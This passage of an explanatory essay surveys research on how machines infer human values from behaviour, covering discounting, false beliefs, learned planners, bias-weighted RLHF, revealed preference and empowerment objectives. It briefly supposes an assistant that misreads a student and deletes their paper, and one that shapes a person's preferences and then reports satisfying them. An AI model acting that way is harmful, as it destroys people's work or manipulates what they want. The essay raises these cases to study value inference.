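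In one test, Evans and colleagues gave their model three trips by the same person, who ended up at a doughnut shop twice and took the long way to the café once. The model put the probability that this person prefers the café at 0.59. When the model did not allow for time inconsistency, it inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café. That is close to the model's figure, but with a margin of error of 7 points, it is also consistent with an even split.

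People's explanations also depended on what they knew about the walker. The 120 participants who had seen earlier trips suggesting that the walker liked the café, and who knew that the walker was well informed, rated explanations that involved temptation highest. Another 71 participants, who lacked this background and wrote their own explanations, more often suggested that the walker preferred one doughnut shop to another or had a false belief, for instance that a closed noodle shop was open. The model and the participants ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest.

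The model makes the normative assumption that people's real preferences are their utilities before discounting. It therefore treats Alice's doughnut as a lapse, whereas someone who counts impatience among her values would say that she got what she wanted. The model also gives each restaurant a fixed utility, so it can't allow for Alice simply liking doughnuts more when she can smell them. Evans and colleagues judge the model's inferences by whether ordinary people agree with them, and they say that finding another standard is a priority for later work.

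### Mistaken beliefs about the world

Suppose the canteen sells its cake and salad in closed boxes, and some people mistake each box for the other. A person who takes the cake box may value cake, or may value salad and think the box contains it. With β = 2, both kinds of people take the cake box with probability 0.88, so an observer cannot tell them apart from any number of lunches.

The machine can make progress if it observes the same person fetching lunch for a friend who has asked for salad. If the person brings back cake, they have probably confused the boxes, and the machine can reinterpret the person's own lunches to account for that confusion. But this works only because the person's goal, to bring the friend salad, is already known.

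*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses this approach to infer what people believe about the effects of their actions. The algorithm starts with a person's actions on tasks where the reward is known. It looks for beliefs under which those actions would be near-optimal, then uses those beliefs to infer the person's goals on new tasks. It needs several training tasks because, with only one, any action could be explained by a belief that the action leads straight to the goal.

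In a simulation, the person moved around a grid of 49 squares with scrambled controls, so that pressing "left" might move them down. An IRL algorithm that assumed they understood the controls failed to learn their reward, but it succeeded when given the beliefs that Reddy and colleagues' method inferred. Another algorithm, which estimated the rewards and the beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the method that started from known rewards. Reddy and colleagues relate this to Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

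They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. The players crashed often, and their moves would have been closer to optimal if the game had run more slowly. An assistant used this to infer where each player was trying to go next, then fired the thrusters that would actually take them there. With the assistant, the players' rate of successful landings rose significantly. Their average agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

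This is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful for helping people, but weaker evidence that the players held those beliefs, since someone with slow reactions might play the same way. Reddy and colleagues themselves point out that a person who knows the real physics may still plan with a simpler version of it. The game also didn't test what the method infers about people's values, because everyone was trying to land.

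Economists have studied the same problem for decades. With two states and two actions, a person's choice probabilities amount to two numbers. From these, an economist would have to determine four rewards, four beliefs about where each action leads and a discount factor. Rawat and Rust describe several ways of closing the gap:

- *Rational expectations* is the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which the economist can estimate from what actually happens.
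- An *anchor action* is an action in each state whose reward the economist takes as known. If the beliefs and the discount factor are also known, the choice probabilities then determine all the other rewards.
- Where the whole reward seems obvious, the economist can infer beliefs instead. One study of professional tennis assumed that servers get 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. From the directions in which they served, it inferred how they thought each direction affected their chances.

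Rational expectations is an assumption about facts, but it affects the inferred values. A machine that makes this assumption can't explain a bad choice by ignorance, so someone who doesn't know that a dish contains nuts will look like someone who doesn't mind them. The anchor action is closer to a normative assumption, because it sets what something is worth to the person. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor produces wrong rewards even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly. A perfect fit is easy to get, because a Boltzmann model can reproduce any behaviour exactly if each action's reward is set to the logarithm of its probability. The tennis study assumes that servers care only about winning the game. If some of them also wanted to save their energy, the method would have wrongly counted part of that wish as a belief about where to serve.

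### Learning the whole planner

Building the wrong bias into a machine's model of a person can lead it to infer the wrong values. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late after losing sleep over it. People often underestimate how long a task will take, and a machine that accounted for this would infer that the student wanted to finish on time. A machine that attributed the behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

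Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which lets the machine combine evidence from many tasks. This evidence still cannot distinguish a reward from its negative, so they also assume either that the machine is given the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

Their planner is a neural network that takes the map of a gridworld and a reward function, and returns the probability of each move. Given a set of observed moves, the same training procedure can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards. This leads to two algorithms:

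- *Known rewards first.* The machine trains the network on tasks whose rewards it knows. It then freezes the network and looks for the rewards that best explain the person's moves in the remaining tasks.
- *Joint training from a near-optimal start.* The machine first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and uses it to make an initial guess at the person's rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's moves.

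They tested the algorithms on random 14×14 gridworlds, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. They simulated six demonstrators: an optimal planner, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, one that overestimated the chance that a move would go as intended, and one that underestimated it. Each also had a noisy version that chose its moves by the Boltzmann formula. Every algorithm received 8,000 demonstrations, and the one that used known rewards was also given the rewards for 7,000 of them.

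Shah and colleagues scored each method by having a machine act optimally on the inferred rewards and measuring what percentage of the maximum possible true reward it collected. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes optimality | 87 | 47 | 67.0 |
| Neural planner, assumes Boltzmann | 75 | 85 | 79.7 |
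| Known rewards first | 87 | 92 | 89.5 |
| Joint training, near-optimal start | 87 | 86 | 86.4 |
| Joint training, no such start | 3 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner | 96 | 48 | 71.9 |

Both learning algorithms did better on average than either fixed assumption. When joint training did not start from the assumption that people are close to optimal, it recovered almost nothing of value, although it predicted the demonstrators' moves better than any other method. That assumption therefore accounts for about 84 of the 86 points that joint training scored with it.

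The exact planner in the last row replaces the neural network with a direct calculation of the best moves. When the demonstrator was optimal, it collected 98.1 per cent of the possible reward, compared with 86.9 and 88.5 per cent for the two learning algorithms. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a neural planner is much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases, but their full results support this only for demonstrators without noise. With the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner collected 8.7 per cent, and its average over all twelve demonstrators is lower than that of either learning algorithm. They didn't test an exact planner that accounted for Boltzmann noise, which would have been harder for the learning algorithms to beat.

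When the gridworld demonstrators had a bias but no noise, assuming they were optimal worked as well as learning the bias. Shah and colleagues think this is because such a demonstrator usually reaches the best square in the end, and a machine can do nearly as well as possible by going to that square and staying there. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about biases that change where a person ends up. It also kept each demonstrator's bias the same across thousands of tasks, while real people may have different biases in different parts of their lives.

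A better network could narrow the gap between 87 and 98 per cent, but it would still need either known rewards or an initial assumption that the person acts near-optimally to determine what counts as success. That assumption is least safe for the people whose errors matter most. If someone with a severe addiction acts against their own values most of the time, an algorithm that starts from it will tend to infer that they value the addiction.

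### Copying people whose goal is known

Laidlaw and colleagues also relied on known goals when they trained their assistant for building houses in Minecraft. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people, who worked alone in half of them and with an experienced player in the other half. Each participant saw the target house in the game as a transparent outline, which the experienced player couldn't see.

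The researchers then compared eight human models. Two were trained with reinforcement learning to build the target as well as possible, one with enough randomness to approximate Boltzmann rationality. Three imitated the recordings. The last three combined imitation with planning. They started from an imitation model's prediction of what a person would do, then searched ahead for actions that would also bring the house closer to the target. The table compares four of the models with real people. The prediction error is higher when a model gives less probability to the actions that people took when building alone.

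| Builder | Prediction error | Share of house complete after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planning only | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation only | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation and planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models that only maximized reward built far faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. The imitation model predicted single actions well but built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. The combined model predicted actions almost as well and built at nearly human speed. In simulated tests, assistants trained with the combined models also tended to work best with other human models.

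Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated games with the combined human model, so that it learned to guess the target from the builder's moves. The finished assistant contains no likelihood formula, but the human model still determines what it infers, so its guesses are reliable only for people who build roughly as the model does.

Real people were similar enough for the assistant to be useful. They needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate the experienced player and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants particularly liked how it learned from corrections. After they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others itself.

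In this study, the outline serves as a normative assumption. A block that doesn't match it counts as an error, even if the participant thought the house looked better that way. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar game, in which one language model plays a person with a written task and another judges whether the chatbot has completed it. The written task would take the place of the outline. Outside such a game, people seldom have a complete description of what they want.

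### People who are still learning

Some poor choices are experiments. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers best. The researchers ask what a machine can infer from watching such a person, under two assumptions about how people learn.

The weaker assumption is that the person's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. A machine can then find good options by predicting that whatever the person chose last is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person loses at most 50 points over 1,000 films by not always picking the best kind, the machine's predictions lose at most 51. But the machine can't learn how strong the preference is, because somebody who has settled on thrillers may watch almost nothing else. The researchers prove that for any inference algorithm, there is a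 learner of this kind whose rewards the algorithm estimates with an average error that never shrinks to zero.

The stronger assumption is that the person makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that approach the true values over time. How often they still watch a comedy then indicates how much they prefer thrillers. Their early, badly informed choices distort this frequency, but the effect shrinks as the record grows.

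Under either assumption, a person values what they settle on. That is reasonable for films, but less so for habits that people regret. If someone tries a cigarette at 16 and smokes more each year, the machine would infer that they are gradually discovering how much they like smoking, and would treat the days they don't smoke as mistakes.

### Giving less weight to doubtful judgements

A person who turns down a suggestion may dislike it, or may not have the time to check it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model an assistant that suggests changes to a piece of work, such as a program, which the user accepts or rejects:

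P(accept) = logistic(κ · [gain in value − ρ · g(d)])

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half. The distance d measures how large the change is, g converts d into the difficulty of evaluating the change, ρ is how much this difficulty matters to the user, and κ is how decisively they respond.

Suppose that κ is 1, ρ is 0.5 and g(d) is d², and that the assistant assigns equal probability to a rewrite at distance 3 being 3 points better or 3 points worse for the user. If the user rejects the rewrite, an assistant that ignores the difficulty of checking it lowers the probability that it was an improvement from 0.50 to 0.05. An assistant that uses the full formula lowers it only to 0.45, because the user would probably have rejected such a large change even if it was an improvement.

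Zhu and colleagues' assistant reached the user's preferred result 51.5 per cent of the time in simulations where changes were hard to evaluate, while one that ignored the difficulty never did. The simulated users followed the formula exactly, so the simulations don't show how well it describes real users. The formula's normative assumption is that people reject large changes because they are hard to check. Some people may instead prefer their work to stay much as it is, and this assistant would mistake that preference for limited attention.

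*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* applies a similar idea to the people who compare chatbot answers. Before training, a language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced each comparison. The comparison then gets its own rationality parameter:

β = logistic(k · (t − D))

Here t is the level of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a comparison with D = 0.9 gets a β of 0.02, and one with D = 0.1 gets 0.98. A comparison with a β close to zero has very little effect on training, so one sound judgement can outweigh three biased ones.

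The researchers tested this on questions designed to elicit 29 kinds of bias, with simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The chatbot gave the unbiased answer 42.4 per cent of the time before training. Training with a fixed β reduced this to about 1.7 per cent, while the adjusted β raised it to 67.6 per cent. The improvement depended heavily on how often the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, the adjusted β improved on the fixed one by over 80 percentage points. For the four it recognised less than 55 per cent of the time, the improvement was at most 1 percentage point.

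The judge also required human input, because on some kinds of question it consistently identified the biased answer as the unbiased one. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse the judge's scores. Like the assumption that β is positive in the ordinary Boltzmann model, the labels determine which of two opposite interpretations the machine adopts. The labels depend on a list of biases and an answer key, which together make up the method's normative assumption.

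The researchers acknowledge that overriding what people say they prefer may be paternalistic, but reply that they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is convincing for some biases. For example, people who read a description of a politically active woman called Linda often judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The answer key is harder to defend for the sunk-cost fallacy, one of the biases in a smaller set of questions the researchers also used. Someone who sits through a dull film because they paid for the ticket may be making a mistake, or may dislike leaving things unfinished.

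## The view that there may be no fact dividing values from biases

Some economists, philosophers and AI researchers doubt that there is always a true reward function behind a person's behaviour, even one that an observer couldn't infer from it. They think that, in at least some cases, no fact determines which of a person's choices reflect values and which are errors, so an observer who sorts them has to decide.

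### Revealed preference and the cafeteria

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to study consumers without speculating about their minds. In this approach, called revealed preference, someone prefers cake to salad if they choose cake when they could have had salad. The theory requires only that they be consistent, so they must not choose salad on another day when the same cake is on offer. It doesn't allow for mistakes, because it defines what a person prefers as whatever they choose.

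Rawat and Rust describe a study that used this idea to infer Danish consumers' preferences from how they bought and traded cars under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The researchers predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off. They used purchases as a guide to welfare, but if buyers tend to ignore future fuel costs, the same purchases could support a different conclusion.

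Psychologists have since found many ways in which choices depend on how someone presents the options. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the example of a cafeteria, where the order of the dishes affects what people take. Suppose a person takes cake whenever cake comes first and salad whenever salad comes first, although both are always in plain view. Their choices now violate Samuelson's requirement, and several accounts of them are possible:

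- They prefer salad, but cake at the front tempts them.
- They prefer cake, but salad at the front makes them feel they ought to take it.
- They like both equally and take whichever is nearer.
- They want cake when cake comes first and salad when salad comes first.

On the last account, the person has no preference between the dishes for the order to distort, so it makes no sense to ask which of their choices shows what they really prefer. Whoever lays out the counter still has to decide which dish goes first.

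### How welfare economists decide which choices count

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 that economists should keep relying on choices but record the conditions in which people make them. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d stands for conditions such as the order of the dishes. One option is unambiguously better than another if, in every situation that counts, the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Neither dish in the cafeteria is unambiguously better than the other, so the economist leaves them unranked.

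Bernheim and Rangel also let the analyst exclude situations in which other evidence suggests that the person misunderstood their options. Suppose a camera shows that, on days when cake comes first, the person never looks at the salad. If the analyst excludes those days, only the days when salad comes first remain, and salad counts as the better dish. But if the person never looks past the first dish on any day, the same rule leaves the analyst with no choices to use.

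In 2008 Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued that choices can reveal mistakes too, given some assumptions about what people want. For example, after a fair coin has landed heads five times, someone might pay £6 for a ticket that wins £10 if the next toss is tails. If they want money, don't enjoy gambling and don't care which side comes up, they must believe that tails is more likely than heads, which is false. The equivalent assumption in the cafeteria is that nobody cares about the order of the dishes for its own sake. It implies that a person who does prefer one of the dishes is making a mistake on some days, but it doesn't show which days.

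Both proposals rely on what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) raise a deeper objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They criticise economists who treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this procedure implicitly divides a person into an inner rational agent and a psychological shell that traps it. This is much like the division into a planner and a reward function.

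We can test the idea by imagining that the person in the cafeteria has unlimited attention, perfect self-control and full knowledge of what each dish will do to them. They may still feel more like cake when they see cake first. Neither logic nor nutrition determines which dish they ought to feel like eating, so better reasoning need not lead them to one answer.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the economists by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, and structural rationality concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist can hold people's preferences to a standard of coherence without supposing that there is a perfect reasoner inside them. This answers the psychological objection, but the standard doesn't determine which dish a person prefers, because always taking cake and always taking salad are both coherent.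 Even a consistent preference for whichever dish comes first is coherent if order can be one of the things a person cares about.

### Whether people must be largely reasonable

The philosopher Donald Davidson found a similar problem in translation. An interpreter of an unknown language knows only what its speakers say and when they say it. To work out what a sentence means, the interpreter has to assume something about the speaker's beliefs, but the sentence is the main evidence for those beliefs. Davidson argued that the interpreter can avoid this circularity only by assuming that speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right about the world. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, and Davidson applied it to desires and actions as well as to speech. Dennett's intentional stance requires a similar assumption.

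The principle could be an empirical assumption that might have been false, like the assumption that β is positive, or it could be part of what having values means. In the second case, describing someone as wanting the opposite of everything they pursue misuses the word "want", so a machine does not have to rule it out as an unlikely hypothesis.

The second reading is more plausible for a complete reversal than for a single failure. Someone whose hand keeps taking the wrong dish would look annoyed, put it back and complain, so we can make sense of the claim that they wanted salad. If we also reverse the annoyance, the complaints and every plan they make, it is hard to say what would make the claim true. Someone who thinks that values are brain states could answer that a particular brain state makes it true. They would still have to explain why that state counts as wanting salad, and the natural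 explanation is that it normally leads people to seek salad.

Even so, an assistant needs more than charity. If people are largely reasonable, their values can't be the reverse of what they pursue, but any particular choice could still be unreasonable. Charity without limit leads to Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, under which nobody ever makes a mistake. Interpreters must also use their own idea of what is reasonable, and Dennett accepted that some questions might therefore have no answer. In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", he imagined two observers who see different patterns in the same behaviour and dismiss different parts of it as noise. He thought there might be no deeper fact about which of them was right.

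In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a more specific form of charity. They would have machines assume that people are *resource rational*, making sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. On this assumption, a habit can be a reasonable way to save the effort of planning, and a decision is better evidence of what someone wants if they thought about it for longer. If the person in the cafeteria takes the first dish only when in a hurry, and takes salad whenever they have time to think, the machine would infer that they prefer salad.

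Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest this may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found with simplicity. But it gives deliberate choices more authority than spontaneous ones, and a person who values spontaneity could reasonably object.

### Preferences that people construct

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether a preference is the right thing to look for. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values such as health, beauty or honesty. A person first evaluates the options by each of these standards, then weighs the standards against one another where they can, and then decides. The order of the dishes could influence the weighing. The person would then have stable views about which dish is tastier and which is healthier, but no fixed rate at which they trade taste for health, so there would be a fact about their values but not about their preference.

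Benavoli and colleagues analyse mathematically what happens when a machine models such a person as having a single utility. Suppose cake scores 1 for taste and 0 for health, and salad scores the reverse. Each day the person chooses between them, putting a slightly different weight on taste, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. They choose cake when the weight is above 0.5, which happens on 84 per cent of days. A machine that assumes β = 2 infers that cake is worth 0.83 points more than salad and treats the choices of salad as mistakes, even though the person never misjudged anything. If stale cake were worse than fresh cake for both taste and health, they would never choose it over fresh cake, so their apparent noise comes only from trading one value for another.

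Benavoli and colleagues let people answer that two options are incomparable, and have the machine learn several utilities instead of one, to avoid forcing a ranking where the person has none. But someone might also decline to choose because they can't tell which of two similar options is better, which Benavoli and colleagues treat as a limit on rationality. A person can therefore give the same answer because they hold several values or because they fail to perceive a difference.

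Further answers can sometimes distinguish a person's limits from their values, provided the limits have the form the machine assumes. Suppose the person sees a difference in value only when it is larger than a fixed amount σ. If they clearly prefer salad A to salad B, and salad B to salad C, then A and C differ by more than 2σ, so cake can't be within σ of both. If the person can't rank cake against either A or C, their difficulty can't come only from failing to see small differences.

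If people construct preferences as they choose, an assistant can help construct them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a standard of satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they come to want. An assistant that lays out the cafeteria counter could put either salad or cake first, observe the person taking it, and report that it had satisfied their preference.

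One response is to aim at the preferences people would have if they knew more and thought for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this works when people are correcting a false belief or discovering their tastes, but less well when their values themselves change. Someone may practise an art form in order to come to appreciate it, and their later tastes are not better informed than their earlier ones in a way that settles which an assistant should serve. People can also adapt to an oppressive situation until they stop wanting what it denies them.

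Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore align a general assistant with a shared ideal of what a good assistant does. Such an assistant would help a person make an informed choice between options they find hard to compare, without pretending to know which is best. It would avoid manipulating their values, and might refuse to help them harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that chatbot training already works partly this way, because annotators judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it.

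This replaces a judgement about what one person really wants with a judgement about how assistants ought to behave, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say everyone affected should negotiate. The public can debate that judgement more easily than a likelihood function. The assistant still needs a human model, though, because it has to learn each user's goals, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend structured models of human decision-making for this.

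### Helping without inferring rewards

Other researchers try to avoid inferring what people want. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an assistant should instead increase a person's *empowerment*, their ability to control what happens around them. Goal inference can go badly wrong if the assistant has the wrong list of possible goals, whereas clearing an obstacle out of someone's way may help with many goals.

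*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) develops a version that works in larger environments. It measures *effective empowerment* by the mutual information between a person's action and a later state of the world, which is the number of bits the action provides about that state. If a person asks for cake half the time and salad half the time, and always gets what they ask for, each request provides one bit. If the salad has run out and they get cake either way, the request provides none. An assistant that maximises this quantity would restock the salad without needing to know which dish the person prefers.

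However, an action can't provide more information than its unpredictability allows. Someone who takes cake on 88 per cent of days has at most 0.53 bits of effective empowerment from lunch, and someone who takes it every day has none, even at a fully stocked counter. The person who always takes the first dish also scores zero, whichever dish that is. The assistant doesn't have to decide which of this person's choices reveals a preference, but the measure gives it no reason to favour one layout over the other. Older definitions of empowerment take the maximum over everything a person could do. This would give one bit in all these cases, but it is harder to compute.

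The link between empowerment and what people want also depends on a familiar human model. The researchers prove that, if the assistant looks far enough ahead,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) · (person's average reward).

High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain level of reward. But the proof assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational with a positive β, that every state is reachable, and that the person's reward function is drawn from a uniform distribution over the possible ones. Under that distribution, lunch on the floor is as likely to be valuable as lunch on the table. The algorithm can run without these assumptions, but the proof then no longer guarantees that it helps people.

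The researchers tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with simulated humans trained to imitate recorded play. The table shows the average reward with different assistants.

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Reward inference | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The empowering assistant did best in all three kitchens. This is weaker evidence against inferring rewards than it appears, because the assistant that inferred rewards was hardly better than random in two kitchens and much worse in the third. With a stronger method of inference, it might have done as well as the empowering assistant.

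*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code. The assistant learns to complete predictable text and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. For each training example, the method uses a language model to estimate probabilities and takes the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1/16 (about 0.06) and the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The product is 0.41 after three pieces and 0.04 after four, so the assistant learns to suggest three.

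Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained model that could suggest up to 20 tokens, or short pieces of text, at a time. In 78 per cent of cases, they said they would enjoy using the empowering assistant more. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent for the other model, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The empowering assistant made fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long. The study doesn't show how much of the assistant's advantage came from the theory of empowerment rather than from interrupting people less.

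Even an assistant that completes only what is predictable assumes that people don't mind handing over whatever others can predict, including habits and common mistakes. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could take predictable actions automatically. In the cafeteria, such an assistant would fetch whichever dish came first, treating the habit as something the person wants help with, although they might prefer help breaking it.

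Increasing someone's empowerment can also conflict with what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child. They will have fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to discourage them for that reason. The designer also has to decide whose control matters. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a grid to help one user while a bystander pursued other goals. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions.

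Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make such decisions explicit. Their assistant never forms a belief about a person's actual goal. It estimates the probability C that the person would attain each goal they might have, and defines their power in bits as

log₂ Σ C²

where the sum runs over the possible goals. Squaring C gives more credit for reliable control than for a small chance of many outcomes. Heitzig and Potham also choose a way of combining people's power that favours those who have little, and under which no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to another. They present these choices as axioms, so a critic can see exactly what to dispute.

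To estimate C, the assistant still needs a model of how people behave when they have a given goal. Suppose the only goals are cake and salad, and delays don't matter. If the model predicts that the person gets whichever dish they want with probability 0.88, their power is log₂(0.88² + 0.88²), or 0.63 bits. If it predicts that they take the first dish whatever they want, they always attain one goal and never the other, so their power is log₂(1 + 0), or zero. Under the second model, the habit is an obstacle between the person and their goals. The assistant therefore doesn't have to infer which dish the person wants, but it still has to assume whether taking the first dish is a failure to get it.

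### Errors that people recognise as their own

The best reason to think that values and errors really differ is that people often distinguish the two themselves. Someone who picks up a box in the canteen thinking it holds salad, but finds cake, will take it back and ask for salad. Their false belief led them to the wrong dish, and they say so. Explaining this doesn't require assuming there is a perfectly rational agent inside them.

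People sometimes disown their reasoning as well, as the Allais paradox shows. In the early 1950s the economist Maurice Allais put this puzzle to the statistician Leonard Savage, who had proposed a set of axioms for rational choice. Savage later presented the puzzle as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
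| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage at first preferred A to B but D to C. The table shows why this violates his own axioms. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so only the first 11 tickets can matter. On those tickets, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. When Savage saw this, he changed his second choice to C and said he had corrected an error. An assistant that pointed out the conflict would have helped Savage by his own standards.

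Other people understand the table and keep both of their original choices, perhaps because they would bitterly regret drawing ticket 1 after turning down a certain $500,000. They value certainty for its own sake, so the same pair of choices is not an error for them. This supports the view that no general rule about behaviour separates values from biases. It doesn't support the stronger claim that there is never a fact about whether an individual's choices reflect a value or a bias, since Savage and the people who disagree with him differ in what they accept on reflection.

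What people accept on reflection can depend on who asks them and how, so it won't settle every case. Giving a person's considered view more authority than their impulse is also a value judgement. But many people make that judgement about themselves, which gives an assistant a better reason to follow it than a designer's opinion does. The person in the cafeteria may have no settled preference between cake and salad and still ask for the salad to be placed first.

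## Whether a small error in the human model means a small error in values

Even when a person has settled values, a machine has to infer them using a partly wrong model of human behaviour. No one expects that model ever to be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct values. If it does, better psychology should reliably lead to better assistants. If it doesn't, even a tiny error in the model could lead an assistant to work towards something the person doesn't want. Researchers have proved theorems that seem to support each answer.

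### A bound on the error

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study a machine that chooses the reward parameter θ that makes the recorded actions most probable. They measure error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions, which is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more. They measure error in the inferred values by the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one.

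The negative result covers any task with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any human model, any record of actions and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that limit in every situation but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. The error doesn't depend on an unlikely record, since every action in it is the one this person was most likely to take.

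In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers are worth most to people with θ near 1, and low numbers to people with θ near 0. If the person picks exactly 1, a machine that models people as noisily rational infers that θ is near 1. But suppose people with θ near 0 wildly overrate the numbers in a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that this quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour, so the human model is almost perfect. Yet the quirk makes them much more likely to pick exactly 1, and this person's true θ is near 0.

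Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions that someone happened to record. With a further assumption, they prove a positive result:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · (average KL divergence)

The average is over the situations the person actually gets into. The assumption, strong log-concavity, is that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, bends downwards everywhere by at least c. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as θ rises must not become attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate more valuable to them should never lead them to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues also give a counterexample, a small grid in which moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing the person move up is then evidence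 for two separate ranges of θ, and a slight change in the human model could switch the machine's inference from one range to the other.

With unlimited data, the true θ fits the data worse than the best-fitting θ by at most the divergence. If the two values are a distance d apart, the curvature makes the true θ fit worse by at least c · d²/2. So c · d²/2 is at most the divergence, and rearranging gives the theorem's bound.

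In the canteen example, let θ be how much more cake is worth to the person than salad, somewhere between −1 and 1. With β = 2, c is 0.42. If the true θ is 0.5, the Boltzmann model predicts that the person takes cake on 73 per cent of days. Suppose they take it on 78 per cent. The divergence is 0.0064, so the theorem limits the error in θ to 0.17. The machine infers 0.63, an error of 0.13.

If θ could lie anywhere between −5 and 5, c would fall to 0.00018, and the same divergence would allow an error of 8.4. People with strong preferences almost never take the other dish, so their choices are poor evidence of exactly how strong those preferences are. The bound can therefore be true but too loose to be useful.

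The bounds that Hong and colleagues derive for particular biases have the same problem. They show that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor. But with the numbers from one of their simulations (five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98), the bound on the divergence is 500 if the person's discount factor is 0.97. A bound that large rules out very little, so the simulations are better evidence.

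In that simulation, a person crosses a slippery grid towards a distant goal, past lava and a safer stopping point worth 1. Short-sighted people tend to stop at the safer point, and a machine that doesn't account for this underestimates the goal's value. In all three layouts, the error in θ rose less than proportionally with the divergence. The same was true in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Reddy and colleagues also used, where θ was the position of the landing pad and the simulated players either misjudged the thrusters or were still learning.

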